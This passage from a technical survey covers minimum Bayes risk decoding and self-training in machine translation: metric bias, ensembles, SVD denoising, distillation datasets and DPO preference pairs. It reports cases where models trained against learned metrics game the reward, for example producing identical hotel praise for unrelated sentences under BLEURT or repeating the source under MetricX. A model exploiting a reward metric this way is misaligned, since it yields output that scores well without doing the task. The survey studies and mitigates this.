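| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with COMET, 2020 version | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET, 2021 version | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
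| MBR with COMET, 2020 version retrained | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

The automatic check counted some harmless differences as errors, such as "15:00" for "3 pm", so Amrhein and Sennrich inspected every apparent number error by hand. Genuine errors affected 4.4% of numbers with BLEU as the utility, 4.6% with chrF++ (a version of chrF that also compares words), 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 version. The 2021 version did worse than the 2020 version although its training data came from detailed error marking.

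They then altered one detail of a human translation at a time and measured how much its average COMET score against the same 100 samples fell. Changing ordinary nouns lowered the score by an average of 0.232, changing names by 0.068 and changing numbers by 0.037. To check whether poor pseudo-references explained the difference, they repeated the test by altering beam search translations and scoring them against two human translations. The drops grew to 0.360, 0.123 and 0.068, but changing a noun still lowered the score about five times as much as changing a number, so the weakness was in COMET itself.

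Retraining helped only partly. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 examples to COMET's 640,000 training examples. In the added examples, they deliberately damaged numbers and names and lowered the human ratings. All four results improved (last row of the table), but each stayed below the result for the better of the two overlap metrics. These versions of COMET are now old. Removing one known weakness leaves unknown ones that selection will then exploit.

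### Better scores without better translations

The largest test of metric bias with human raters came two years later, in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024). Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag used epsilon sampling to draw 128 translations per source text from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. They selected from these with many metrics, some of them reference-free. Experts marked the errors in translations of 400 source segments for each of six language pairs.

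MBR decoding with MetricX cut MetricX's average predicted penalty from 1.58 to 0.66, but the experts' ratings showed no comparable improvement. In those ratings, selection with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding, and it was sometimes worse. Other neural metrics also overestimated the quality of the selected translations, so they did not reveal the problem.

This seems to contradict the earlier study in which Freitag and colleagues found that professional translators preferred MBR decoding with BLEURT to beam search. The results may differ because the earlier study had more errors to correct. Its small model made many errors with beam search from English to German, but few from German to English, where the improvement was not significant. A large language model's greedy translations have fewer errors, and if its samples are all of similar quality, σ_q is small and the metric's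 errors determine more of the choices. If this explanation is right, MBR decoding with a single metric becomes less useful as the translation model improves, unless the metric improves too.

### Why a second metric does not settle the question

A common precaution is to select with one metric and evaluate with another, but this works only if the two metrics make different errors. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term metric interference for cases where the same or related metrics both shape a system's outputs and evaluate them. The interference is direct when a metric chooses the outputs, as in MBR decoding, and indirect when it influences the model's training.

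The test of direct interference used the 7-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2, a language model specialised in translation, with 20 candidates per input. The table shows English-to-Chinese results. CometKiwi is a metric related to COMET that does not need a reference translation.

| Method | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
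| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

Each metric was highest when it was used as the utility. With COMET as the utility, CometKiwi and MetricX also improved, while chrF and BLEU fell by about four points. On one language pair, COMET and BLEURT each fell slightly when the other was the utility, but on the other three pairs, selection raised the scores on all the neural metrics. Ordinarily, if one system beats another by more than one COMET point, people prefer it more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues warn that this rule is too optimistic when COMET was used to select the translations.

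Overlap metrics also penalise good paraphrases, so the fall in chrF and BLEU does not by itself prove that quality fell. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) examined conflicts between BLEU and BLEURT in a model trained to raise its BLEURT score. Among translations for which BLEURT had risen by at least 0.3 while smoothed BLEU had fallen by at least 3%, most had improved. The study also found that BLEURT sometimes gave very different scores to equally good translations, particularly when they contained rare words.

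In a clearer test, Pombal and colleagues compared two ways of improving on the 7-billion-parameter model's greedy translations. When they switched to the 70-billion-parameter version, which involved no selection by a metric, COMET and chrF agreed on whether the translation had become better or worse for more than 70% of the individual texts. With MBR decoding using COMET, agreement fell to about 63%, and for roughly a third of the texts COMET rose while chrF fell. The average can therefore hide a minority of texts with heavily inflated scores. Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings.

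Selection also exploits errors in model judges. On Chinese-to-English translation, MBR decoding with Prometheus raised Prometheus's own grade from 3.54 to 4.06, but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. InstructScore, another language model trained to grade translations, improved only from −6.07 to −5.99. This adds to the doubt about Wu and colleagues' results on general instructions, where Prometheus selected the answers and another model judge graded them.

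This problem has already affected a public competition. At the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), a version of Tower-v2 that used MBR decoding with COMET came first in all 11 language pairs in the automatic ranking, but not in the human ranking. The organisers based the automatic ranking on MetricX and CometKiwi, so using different metrics for selection and evaluation did not prevent the problem. The following year, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that their automatic scores might favour systems that use MBR decoding or reference-free re-ranking, and said that the human ranking would replace the automatic one.

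Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct the inflated scores. Their method, MintAdjust, learns to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on several other metrics. It is trained on translations that no metric has selected, and its predictions then replace the inflated COMET scores. On the 2024 competition data, the predictions ranked systems about as accurately as unadjusted COMET overall (0.828 for both, where 1 is perfect agreement with people) and slightly better among the strongest systems (0.685 against 0.678). Switching to another neural metric did not help, as xCOMET alone scored 0.820 overall and MetricX alone scored 0.822.

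### Combining several metrics

A candidate that exploits a weakness in one metric may still score poorly on others, so Kovacs and colleagues selected translations with an ensemble of metrics. Raw scores are hard to combine because the metrics use different scales, and a lower score is better for MetricX but worse for COMET. Rank averaging avoids this problem by ranking all the candidates under each metric and choosing the one with the best average rank. Reference-free metrics can be included, since they also produce a ranking.

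An invented example with four candidates shows how it works.

| Candidate | MetricX rank | COMET rank | chrF rank | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.00 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.33 |

MetricX alone would select A, which the other two metrics rank last, but the ensemble selects B. Ranks don't reflect the size of the differences between scores, so a hugely inflated score from one metric counts no more than a narrow first place. But a large, real difference in quality also counts no more than a small one.

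In the expert ratings, an ensemble of this kind did significantly better than greedy decoding, while single metrics generally did not. This is the best evidence for any of the remedies because it comes from people. But an ensemble cannot remove an error that all its members share. The metrics with the strongest records have similar designs and are trained on similar human ratings, so adding another of them may help less than adding a weaker metric that works differently. Kamigaito and colleagues averaged eight copies of one metric, which is a narrower remedy because all eight were trained on the same data.

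An ensemble also multiplies the number of metric calls, because each reference-based metric needs its own table of utilities. With 128 samples, five such metrics need 81,920 calls. Kovacs and colleagues also filtered the candidates with reference-free scores and applied MBR decoding only to those that remained. If the filter keeps 32 candidates, which also serve as the pseudo-references, the five tables together need 5,120 calls. Because the filter scores each candidate against the source, it can remove one that agrees with the other samples but mistranslates the text. MBR decoding can then reject an outlier that the filter scored too highly, provided that the metrics used in the two steps do not share the same weakness.

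### Removing noise from the utility table

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, try to reduce the bias with only one metric. They treat the utility table as a signal mixed with noise. Singular value decomposition rewrites any table as a sum of simple layers:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each layer combines one value per candidate (the list u) with one value per pseudo-reference (the list v), and the weight σ gives its size. The first layer captures the strongest pattern in the table, the second the strongest pattern in what is left, and so on. The method has four steps:

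1. Compute the full table of utilities.
2. Subtract the mean of the whole table from every entry and divide by the standard deviation of the whole table.
3. Decompose the result and keep only the first k layers, where k is 1, 2 or 3.
4. Average each row of the simplified table and select the candidate with the highest average.

The second step has to use one mean for the whole table, because subtracting each row's own mean would make every candidate's average zero, and the averages could not rank the candidates.

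Soetedjo and colleagues tested the method on English-to-German translation, with 256 candidates from a model with 418 million parameters. The first layer accounted for 76.5% of the variation in the table of utility scores when the utility was COMET, but only 48.4% when it was BLEU. To check for bias, they averaged the standardised scores of all the metrics not used for selection. The results table shows how much this average differed from its value under ordinary MBR decoding with 256 pseudo-references.

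| Utility | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.085 | −0.119 | −0.042 |
| chrF | −0.116 | +0.060 | +0.014 |
| BLEURT | +0.210 | +0.124 | +0.063 |
| COMET | +0.010 | +0.032 | −0.003 |
| BERTScore | +0.086 | +0.039 | +0.060 |

The clearest success was with BLEURT as the utility and one layer. The BLEURT score fell from 61.1 to 60.1, while BLEU rose from 21.8 to 22.3 and COMET from 77.2 to 77.3. Increasing the number of pseudo-references from 32 to 256 raised the same average by 0.088, less than half as much as this change. The effect was close to zero with COMET as the utility and always negative with BLEU. In one failure with BLEU, the source sentence was "Do I have to pay any duties or customs?" Ordinary MBR decoding chose a good translation, but the new method chose one with "Zölle oder Zölle" ("customs or customs").

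The method appears to be limited in what it can correct, because keeping the first k layers and averaging the rows gives the same scores as a weighted average of the original entries, with one weight for each pseudo-reference. It can therefore reduce the influence of a pseudo-reference that produces erratic scores. But if the metric overrates a candidate against every pseudo-reference, as COMET does with the wrong year, the error bᵢ remains under any weights with a positive sum.

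One result is also easier to explain by reduced noise in the estimate than by reduced bias. With COMET as the utility and two layers, the final COMET score, measured against human references, rose from 83.12 to 83.29. A method that only stopped the system from exploiting COMET should have lowered that score. Soetedjo and colleagues used no human raters, and the metrics in their average may share biases with the utility, so the method is less well supported than ensembles. It does, however, need no further utility calls once the table has been computed.

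### When a metric selects the training data

A model trained on data selected with a metric can also learn to produce the kind of translations that metric scores highly. Pombal and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Gemma, a small open language model from Google, on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. They chose the examples either at random or by taking those with the highest scores from one of three reference-free metrics. The trained models translated from English to Chinese without selecting among candidates. The table gives reference-free xCOMET and MetricX scores for these translations.

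| Training examples chosen by | chrF | COMET | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24.36 | 76.78 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 26.57 | 79.28 | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 26.13 | 77.51 | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 24.04 | 78.74 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

Each metric gave its best score to the model trained on examples selected with that metric, but this bias was weaker than in MBR decoding. Filtering scored better than random selection on most metrics, and filtering with CometKiwi improved the scores on every metric, including chrF and BLEU, for every language pair. The improvement over random data is therefore probably real, but the scores cannot show which filter is best. These examples came from existing collections of translations. When the training examples are outputs of MBR decoding, each one has been selected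 with the metric from many versions of the same text, so more of the metric's errors may reach the model.

The danger is greatest when training rewards the metric directly and repeatedly, because the model can then learn to produce texts that it would almost never have sampled before. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models to raise their expected score on a metric, measured against human references. After training on BLEURT, the English-to-German model translated unrelated sentences into near-identical praise for a hotel's location and helpful staff. The two most frequent versions made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. This text scored 0.87 on BLEURT against the reference "123" and 0.90 against "a". The average BLEURT score rose by 15% during training, while BLEU fell to zero. Yan and colleagues traced the text to the many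 hotel reviews in the translation data, which were probably also in BLEURT's training data.

This collapse depended on the metric and the language. Training on BLEURT did not cause it in the three directions into English, and training on COMET stayed stable, although BLEU fell by 15% when translating from English to German. Combining metrics made training more robust, as did adding the ordinary training loss, which rewards the words of the human translation. Preference training carries a similar risk if it only weakly limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

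Newer metrics also have weaknesses. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used MetricX without a reference to score Chinese translations of an English sentence from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. A Korean translation scored −2.36, and an English paraphrase scored −3.08. When Liu and colleagues used such scores as the reward for reinforcement learning, some models learned to repeat the source sentence. They therefore added two checks that do not depend on MetricX. An output in the wrong language receives −25. Any other output receives its MetricX score plus 20 times an F1 score for how well its words match those of the source, which penalises both omissions and additions. With this reward, their models outperformed LLaMAX, a strong open multilingual model, across 1,414 language directions.

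*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) uses a simpler combination, the average of the CometKiwi and LaBSE scores. LaBSE compares embeddings of the source and the translation, and is included to catch fluent translations that do not match the source in meaning. Across 5,060 translations, the correlation between the two scores was 0.528, low enough for each to catch some errors that the other misses.

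## Fine-tuning on the selected output alone

The simplest way to turn MBR decoding into training data is to keep only the winner. A developer runs the rule on a collection of inputs, then fine-tunes a model to reproduce the selected outputs as if people had written them. For an input x with selected output y*, the training loss is

−Σₜ log p(y*ₜ | x, y*₁, …, y*ₜ₋₁)

which falls as the model gives each token of y* a higher probability. The method needs no human translations, so any text in the source language can serve as input.

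The model that generates the samples is called the teacher, and the model fine-tuned on the selected outputs is called the student. They can be the same model, which then learns to generate directly what it could previously find only by searching through its own samples.

### A small student with two teachers

Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023), in *MBR and QE Finetuning*, tested this on an English-to-German translation model with 375 million parameters, which they had first trained on 89.4 million sentences. The teacher produced 256 translations of each English sentence by epsilon sampling with ε = 0.02, and BLEURT was the utility. After fine-tuning, the student translated with ordinary beam search. Because they had used BLEURT to select the training data, they evaluated the results mainly with the 2020 version of COMET.

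There were two sets of inputs. One had 30,426 sentences from old competition test sets, whose human translations allowed a direct comparison. The other had 200,000 untranslated sentences from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The student was its own teacher in some runs, and in others the teacher was PaLM-2 Bison, a much larger Google language model that Finkelstein and colleagues had fine-tuned on the human translations. The table gives COMET scores for two starting points, the base model and the same model after fine-tuning on human translations.

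| Training translations | Inputs | From the base model | From the human-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.79 | 60.95 |
| Human | 30,426 | 60.95 | – |
| Student's own, beam search | 30,426 | 57.08 | – |
| Student's own, MBR | 30,426 | 58.02 | – |
| Student's own, QE | 30,426 | 59.63 | – |
| Student's own, beam search | 200,000 | – | 60.06 |
| Student's own, MBR | 200,000 | 59.94 | 61.49 |
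| Student's own, QE | 200,000 | 60.49 | 61.11 |
| PaLM-2, greedy search | 200,000 | – | 61.61 |
| PaLM-2, MBR | 200,000 | 63.51 | 63.62 |
| PaLM-2, QE | 200,000 | 62.34 | 62.35 |

MBR decoding with the base model scored 59.35, which is 1.56 points above beam search. Fine-tuning on 30,426 outputs selected by MBR decoding recovered only 0.23 points of that gain, and fine-tuning on human translations of the same sentences worked far better. With 200,000 inputs, the fine-tuned model gained 2.15 points, more than MBR decoding had. Training on the model's own beam search outputs lowered the score from both starting points, so the benefit came from the selection, not from the extra training.

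The larger teacher helped most, and selection again mattered. Fine-tuning the human-tuned model on PaLM-2's greedy translations added 0.66 points, while fine-tuning it on PaLM-2's MBR translations added 2.67. Finkelstein and colleagues attribute the method's success mainly to the quality of the selected translations. But PaLM-2's greedy and MBR translations had similar COMET scores on the test set (63.23 and 63.76), so quality as measured by COMET can't fully explain the difference in gains.

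COMET scores may also be too high for the students trained with MBR, because COMET's developers used the same human ratings as BLEURT's. The best of these students still scored higher than every other trained model on a version of MetricX, which Finkelstein and colleagues included to counter this possible bias.

### Selecting with a reference-free score

The QE rows come from QE fine-tuning, a variant that uses less compute. It replaces MBR decoding with best-of-N, here using a reference-free version of MetricX. For the 200,000 web sentences, MBR scoring used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips for 5.1 hours, while QE scoring used 32 chips of an older generation for 7.3 hours. MBR scoring therefore took 109 times as many chip-hours.

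QE fine-tuning did better than MBR fine-tuning in two of the three comparisons where the student trained on its own outputs, and worse in both comparisons with PaLM-2 as the teacher. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that a weak model's samples make poor pseudo-references, while PaLM-2's are close enough to real translations to be useful. The two variants also used different metrics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule.

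Nine professional translators marked errors in the output of several systems and assigned the usual penalty points. The average penalty was 1.42 for the base model with beam search and 1.18 for the human-tuned model. Further QE fine-tuning lowered it to 1.10 with the student's own translations and 1.09 with PaLM-2's. The translators did not assess any student trained on MBR-selected translations, so the evidence for those students comes only from automatic metrics.

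Selected translations help most where human ones are scarce. For English to German, 30,426 QE selections from the student's own samples helped about as much as 5,000 human translations. For English to Japanese, Finkelstein and colleagues had only 1,000 human translations, and fine-tuning on them raised COMET from 47.04 to 50.96. Fine-tuning on QE selections for the same 1,000 sentences raised it to 51.39, and fine-tuning on PaLM-2's selections for the 200,000 web sentences raised it to 60.63.

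The number of candidates mattered less for training than for decoding. QE data built from 32 candidates per sentence worked as well for fine-tuning the student as data built from 256. A second round of QE fine-tuning on the 30,426 sentences lowered COMET from 59.63 to 58.06. Applying MBR decoding to the student already fine-tuned on MBR-selected outputs for those sentences lowered COMET from 58.02 to 55.21, whereas best-of-N with MetricX raised it to 60.03. Using one metric for both training and decoding apparently compounds that metric's errors.

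### Keeping several translations per input

Many of the samples just below the winner are also good. Wang, Briakou and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Throw Away Data*, kept the n translations with the highest MBR scores out of 256 and trained on all of them with equal weight:

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(y | x), summed over the top n translations y

The teachers were PaLM-2 models of several sizes, and the students were the two smallest. There were about 30,000 inputs for German and 1,000 for Japanese. The utility was BLEURT. The table gives BLEURT scores for translation from English, with a teacher one size larger than the student.

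| Training translations | German, smaller student | Japanese, smaller student | German, larger student | Japanese, larger student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 65.1 | 51.6 | 76.3 | 66.8 |
| Teacher's beam search | 65.4 | 50.8 | 77.6 | 66.7 |
| MBR winner only | 68.1 | 53.4 | 78.4 | 67.5 |
| Top 5 | 69.2 | 55.7 | 78.7 | 68.3 |
| Top 40 | 70.2 | 57.5 | 78.7 | 68.5 |

The smaller student gained most. The larger one, when trained on German, was already close to its teacher's score of 80.1 and gained little from more than the top five translations. Random samples from the teacher did no better than beam search outputs, so the ranking matters as well as the number of examples. Training on the top 40 translations needed about a third as many inputs as training on the top one alone to reach the same quality. But training on several translations per input took 1.2 to 7.8 times as many steps as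 training on beam search outputs.

Other metrics support the result. On a test set drawn from Wikipedia, the smaller German student scored 25.4 on BLEU after training on beam search outputs, 22.1 after training on single winners and 26.9 after training on the top 40. COMET rose at each step, from 78.0 to 79.3 to 81.8. The winner is the translation BLEURT is most likely to have overrated, and training on 39 others as well probably reduces the influence of its peculiarities.

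A stronger teacher did not always produce a better student. The largest PaLM-2 model translated better than the smallest teacher (79.7 against 75.5 on BLEURT). But the smaller student scored only 67.6 when trained on the largest model's top 40 translations, compared with 70.2 when trained on the smallest teacher's. When Wang and colleagues trained this student with a weak teacher first and a stronger one afterwards, its score rose slightly, from 71.3 to 71.8. The reverse order brought no improvement over the weak teacher alone.

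In *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about unselected samples. They trained students with 65 million parameters to translate between English, Swahili, Igbo and Bambara, and compared MBR decoding, beam search and random sampling as ways to generate several translations of each sentence. Sampled translations were individually worse but more varied, and students could still learn more from them than from a single beam search output. The best method depended on the teacher's quality and the amount of text available, so Wang and colleagues' result may not carry over to languages with little data.

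### The NewsPaLM dataset

Few groups have the compute to generate hundreds of samples for each of a million sentences. *Introducing the NewsPaLM MBR and QE Dataset* (Finkelstein, Vilar and Freitag, 2024) released a dataset that others can reuse. PaLM-2 Bison, prompted with five example translations, produced 512 candidates for each English or German news text. MBR decoding with BLEURT selected the translations of single sentences, 998,435 into German and 1,022,344 into English. The dataset also has 925,829 longer passages translated into German and 769,028 into English. These passages were too long for BLEURT, and MBR decoding with MetricX would have taken too much compute, so a reference-free MetricX score was used to select their translations.

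The data were tested by training translation models with 602 million parameters from scratch and, separately, by fine-tuning models already trained on the 296 million sentence pairs from a 2023 competition. The table gives scores on the 2022 version of COMET. The two mixed datasets contain nine parts sentences to one part passages.

| Training translations | From scratch, into German | From scratch, into English | Fine-tuning, into German | Fine-tuning, into English |
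|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition data | 78.79 | 82.41 | – | – |
| Greedy, sentences and passages | 81.67 | 83.30 | 81.49 | 84.14 |
| MBR, sentences | 72.05 | 80.55 | 82.69 | 84.57 |
| QE, passages | 80.62 | 82.33 | 81.83 | 84.27 |
| MBR sentences and QE passages | 79.68 | 82.02 | 82.52 | 84.53 |

Models trained from scratch to translate into German did better with under a million QE-selected passages than with a dataset 300 times larger. For translation into English, the two datasets gave about the same COMET scores, but the passages gave better MetricX scores. Training on PaLM-2's greedy translations of the same texts worked even better, so selection was not the reason for this success. The MBR sentences gave poor results into German mainly because the test contained whole paragraphs, and a model trained only on single sentences handled long inputs poorly.

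In fine-tuning the ranking reversed, and MBR sentences gave the highest COMET score in both directions. Finkelstein and colleagues think selected translations are freer in style and therefore harder for an untrained model to learn. One result supports this: a model that learned from greedy translations first and selected ones afterwards scored 82.78 into German, compared with 81.48 for the opposite order. Fine-tuning also needed less data, since a random quarter of the MBR sentences worked almost as well as all of them. Even a strong model can learn from its own selections, as PaLM-2 improved from 84.54 to 85.64 into German when fine-tuned on its own MBR selections.

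### TranslateGemma uses reference-free scores

Google's TranslateGemma, a family of open translation models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, is a recent example of such training at scale. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes training the general-purpose Gemma 3 models with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, neither of which uses MBR decoding.

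Gemini 2.5 Flash generated 128 translations of each source text, and the team used MetricX-24 without a reference to select the best one. This is best-of-N selection, the same idea as QE fine-tuning. To find source texts likely to benefit, the team first compared one greedy translation with one random sample for each of a million candidate texts per language pair. They kept up to 10,000 texts where the sample's MetricX score improved most over the greedy translation's. The training mixture also included human translations for less common languages and 30% general instruction data.

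The reinforcement learning stage combined five rewards:

- MetricX-24, with an empty reference.
- AutoMQM, a Gemma model fine-tuned to mark translation errors without a reference.
- A model judge that marks phrasing a native speaker would not use.
- A general reward model for abilities such as reasoning and following instructions.
- chrF, measured against the synthetic translation from the first stage.

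Only chrF needs a reference, and that reference is one fixed translation. No reward measures how well a new output agrees with the model's other samples.

On 55 language pairs, the average MetricX penalty of the 27-billion-parameter model fell from 4.04 to 3.09, and COMET rose from 83.1 to 84.4. MetricX was also used to select the data and provide a reward, so the drop in its penalty is weak evidence that the translations improved. Professional translators assessed a different test set and found fewer or less serious errors in the model's output than in Gemma 3's for seven of ten language pairs. The two models were about equal on the two pairs with German as the target. Japanese to English got worse, with the translators' penalty rising from 11.6 to 13.4, because the model mistranslated more names.

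The 12-billion-parameter TranslateGemma scored better than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on both MetricX and COMET, but the translators gave TranslateGemma a higher penalty for seven of the ten language pairs and a lower one for only two.

### What happens to the losing samples

MBR decoding ranks every sample, but fine-tuning on the winner uses only that one. With 256 samples, this discards the order of the other 255 and the gaps between scores, so a sample that wins narrowly counts as much as one that wins clearly.

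In the four-output example, suppose training could adjust the raw score of each whole output separately, and a softmax turned those scores into probabilities. Each training step would then change an output's score in proportion to the output's share of the training targets minus its current probability.

| Output | Expected utility | Push with B as the only target | Push with B, C and D as targets |
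|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.44 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| B | 0.695 | +0.75 | +0.08 |
| C | 0.675 | −0.25 | +0.08 |
| D | 0.635 | −0.20 | +0.13 |

When B is the only target, training pushes C down harder than D, although C is the better output. Adding C and D as targets makes training push them up instead, but D gets the strongest push because it was the least probable of the three. Neither version uses the order of the outputs within a group. In a real network, outputs share parameters, so raising B's probability will usually raise that of similar texts too, but the loss doesn't mark bad samples as ones to avoid.

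This loss of information may be one reason why supervised self-training gained less than preference training in Wu and colleagues' experiments. It may also partly explain why supervised self-training fell short of MBR decoding in Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues' *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026). In *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2023), Yang, Chen and colleagues had already noted that MBR fine-tuning uses only the final translation, and they trained on pairs from the ranked list instead.

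## Preference pairs from the ranked samples: best, middle and worst

A preference pair marks one output for an input as the winner and another as the loser, so a model can learn what to avoid as well as what to imitate. Developers often pay people to choose the winners, but an MBR ranking can also choose them, because any two samples with different scores make a pair. Eight samples yield up to 28 pairs and 32 samples up to 496, so a developer must choose which to use. Yang and colleagues compared four ways of selecting pairs and trained translation models on the selected pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO).

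### The DPO loss

DPO simplifies an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, developers train a reward model on human choices between answers, then train the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of that training, which is to maximise

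E[r(x, y)] − β KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

The symbols have these meanings:

- r(x, y) is the reward for output y to input x, and E is its average over the model's outputs.
- p_θ is the model in training, and θ stands for its parameters.
- p_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. It has nothing to do with reference translations.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution p_θ has moved from p_ref.
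- β sets the cost of that movement.

This problem has a known solution. The best model multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute it exactly for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the model:

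r(x, y) = β log( p*(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

They combined this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that people prefer y_w to y_l as σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and not a standard deviation as in earlier formulas. Both outputs answer the same input, so Z(x) cancels in the subtraction. The loss for a pair with winner y_w and loser y_l is then

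L = −log σ(M)

M = β [ log( p_θ(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( p_θ(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x) ) ]

M is called the reward margin. It is zero at the start, when the two models are identical, and positive once training has raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs, without a separate reward model or further sampling. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as existing methods in experiments on sentiment, summarization and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

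Suppose training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's. With β = 0.7, the margin becomes 0.7 × log 4, or 0.97, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.32. With β = 0.1, the same change gives a margin of only 0.14 and a loss of 0.63. To reach a margin of 0.97, the winner's probability relative to the loser's would have to grow by a factor of about 16,000 instead of 4. A smaller β therefore lets the model move much further from its starting point before the loss levels off.

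Each training step pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, with a strength proportional to β(1 − σ(M)). The factor 1 − σ(M) is 0.5 at the start of training. It approaches 1 for pairs the model orders wrongly and 0 for pairs it orders correctly by a wide margin. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

β matters more with MBR rankings than with human choices, because an MBR ranking always has the same winner for a given pair. If 70% of people prefer one answer and 30% the other, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.85 and rises again at larger margins. With an MBR ranking, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so only the shrinking weight and the end of training limit how far the model moves. The loss also uses only the order of two MBR scores, not the size of the gap between them.

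### Four ways to choose the pairs

Yang and colleagues number the samples from 1 (highest MBR score) to N (lowest). The table lists the pairs that each scheme produces from eight samples, with the winner first.

| Scheme | Pairs from eight ranked samples |
|---|---|
| Best and worst (BW) | (1, 8) |
| Best, middle and worst (BMW) | (1, 4), (4, 8) |
| Consecutive pairs | (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4), (4, 5), (5, 6), (6, 7), (7, 8) |
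| Consecutive pairs with a stride of two | (1, 3), (3, 5), (5, 7) |

The middle sample in BMW is at position N/2, rounded up. A stride skips some ranks so that the model does not have to learn to distinguish between nearly equal samples. It can also leave out the worst samples. For example, a stride of two over eight samples leaves out the lowest-ranked one, and a stride of eight over 32 samples leaves out the bottom seven.

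In the four-output example, the MBR ranking is B (0.695), C (0.675), D (0.635) and A (0.44). BW produces the single pair (B, A), with a gap of 0.255. BMW replaces it with two pairs, (B, C) with a gap of 0.02 and (C, A) with a gap of 0.235. An estimate from a limited number of samples is more likely to reverse B and C than B and A. That mistake would matter little if the ranking were used only to choose an output, but DPO initially gives all these pairs the same weight.

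Suppose again that training could adjust the raw score of each output separately. Fine-tuning on B alone lowered C's score, but DPO with the BW pair raises B's score and lowers A's by the same amount, leaving C and D unchanged. With BMW, the pair (B, C) lowers C's score and the pair (C, A) raises it equally, so C is again unchanged. Both schemes therefore place C between B and A.

The schemes differ in how quickly the weight on each pair falls as the best and worst samples move apart. When the margin between best and worst is 2, the BW pair has a weight of 0.12. Under BMW, each of the two pairs has a margin of 1 and a weight of 0.27. If seven consecutive pairs shared the same total margin evenly, each would have a weight of 0.43, close to the initial 0.5. Longer chains of pairs therefore tend to drive the best and worst samples further apart. In a real network, the middle sample also has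 effects of its own, because similar texts share parameters.

### Translation models trained on MBR pairs

Yang and colleagues, who presented their work at the NAACL conference in June 2024, used two open multilingual models with 7.1 billion parameters each. BLOOMZ follows general instructions, and BLOOMZ-mt has additional training on translation. They also made a third model by fine-tuning BLOOMZ-mt on human translations. The procedure had five steps:

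1. Sample 8, 16 or 32 translations of each source text at a temperature of 0.7.
2. Rank them by MBR score, with BLEURT as the utility and the same samples as pseudo-references.
3. Form pairs with one of the four schemes.
4. Train for one pass through the pairs with DPO, using the original model as the reference model.
5. Translate new texts with beam search, keeping four partial translations.

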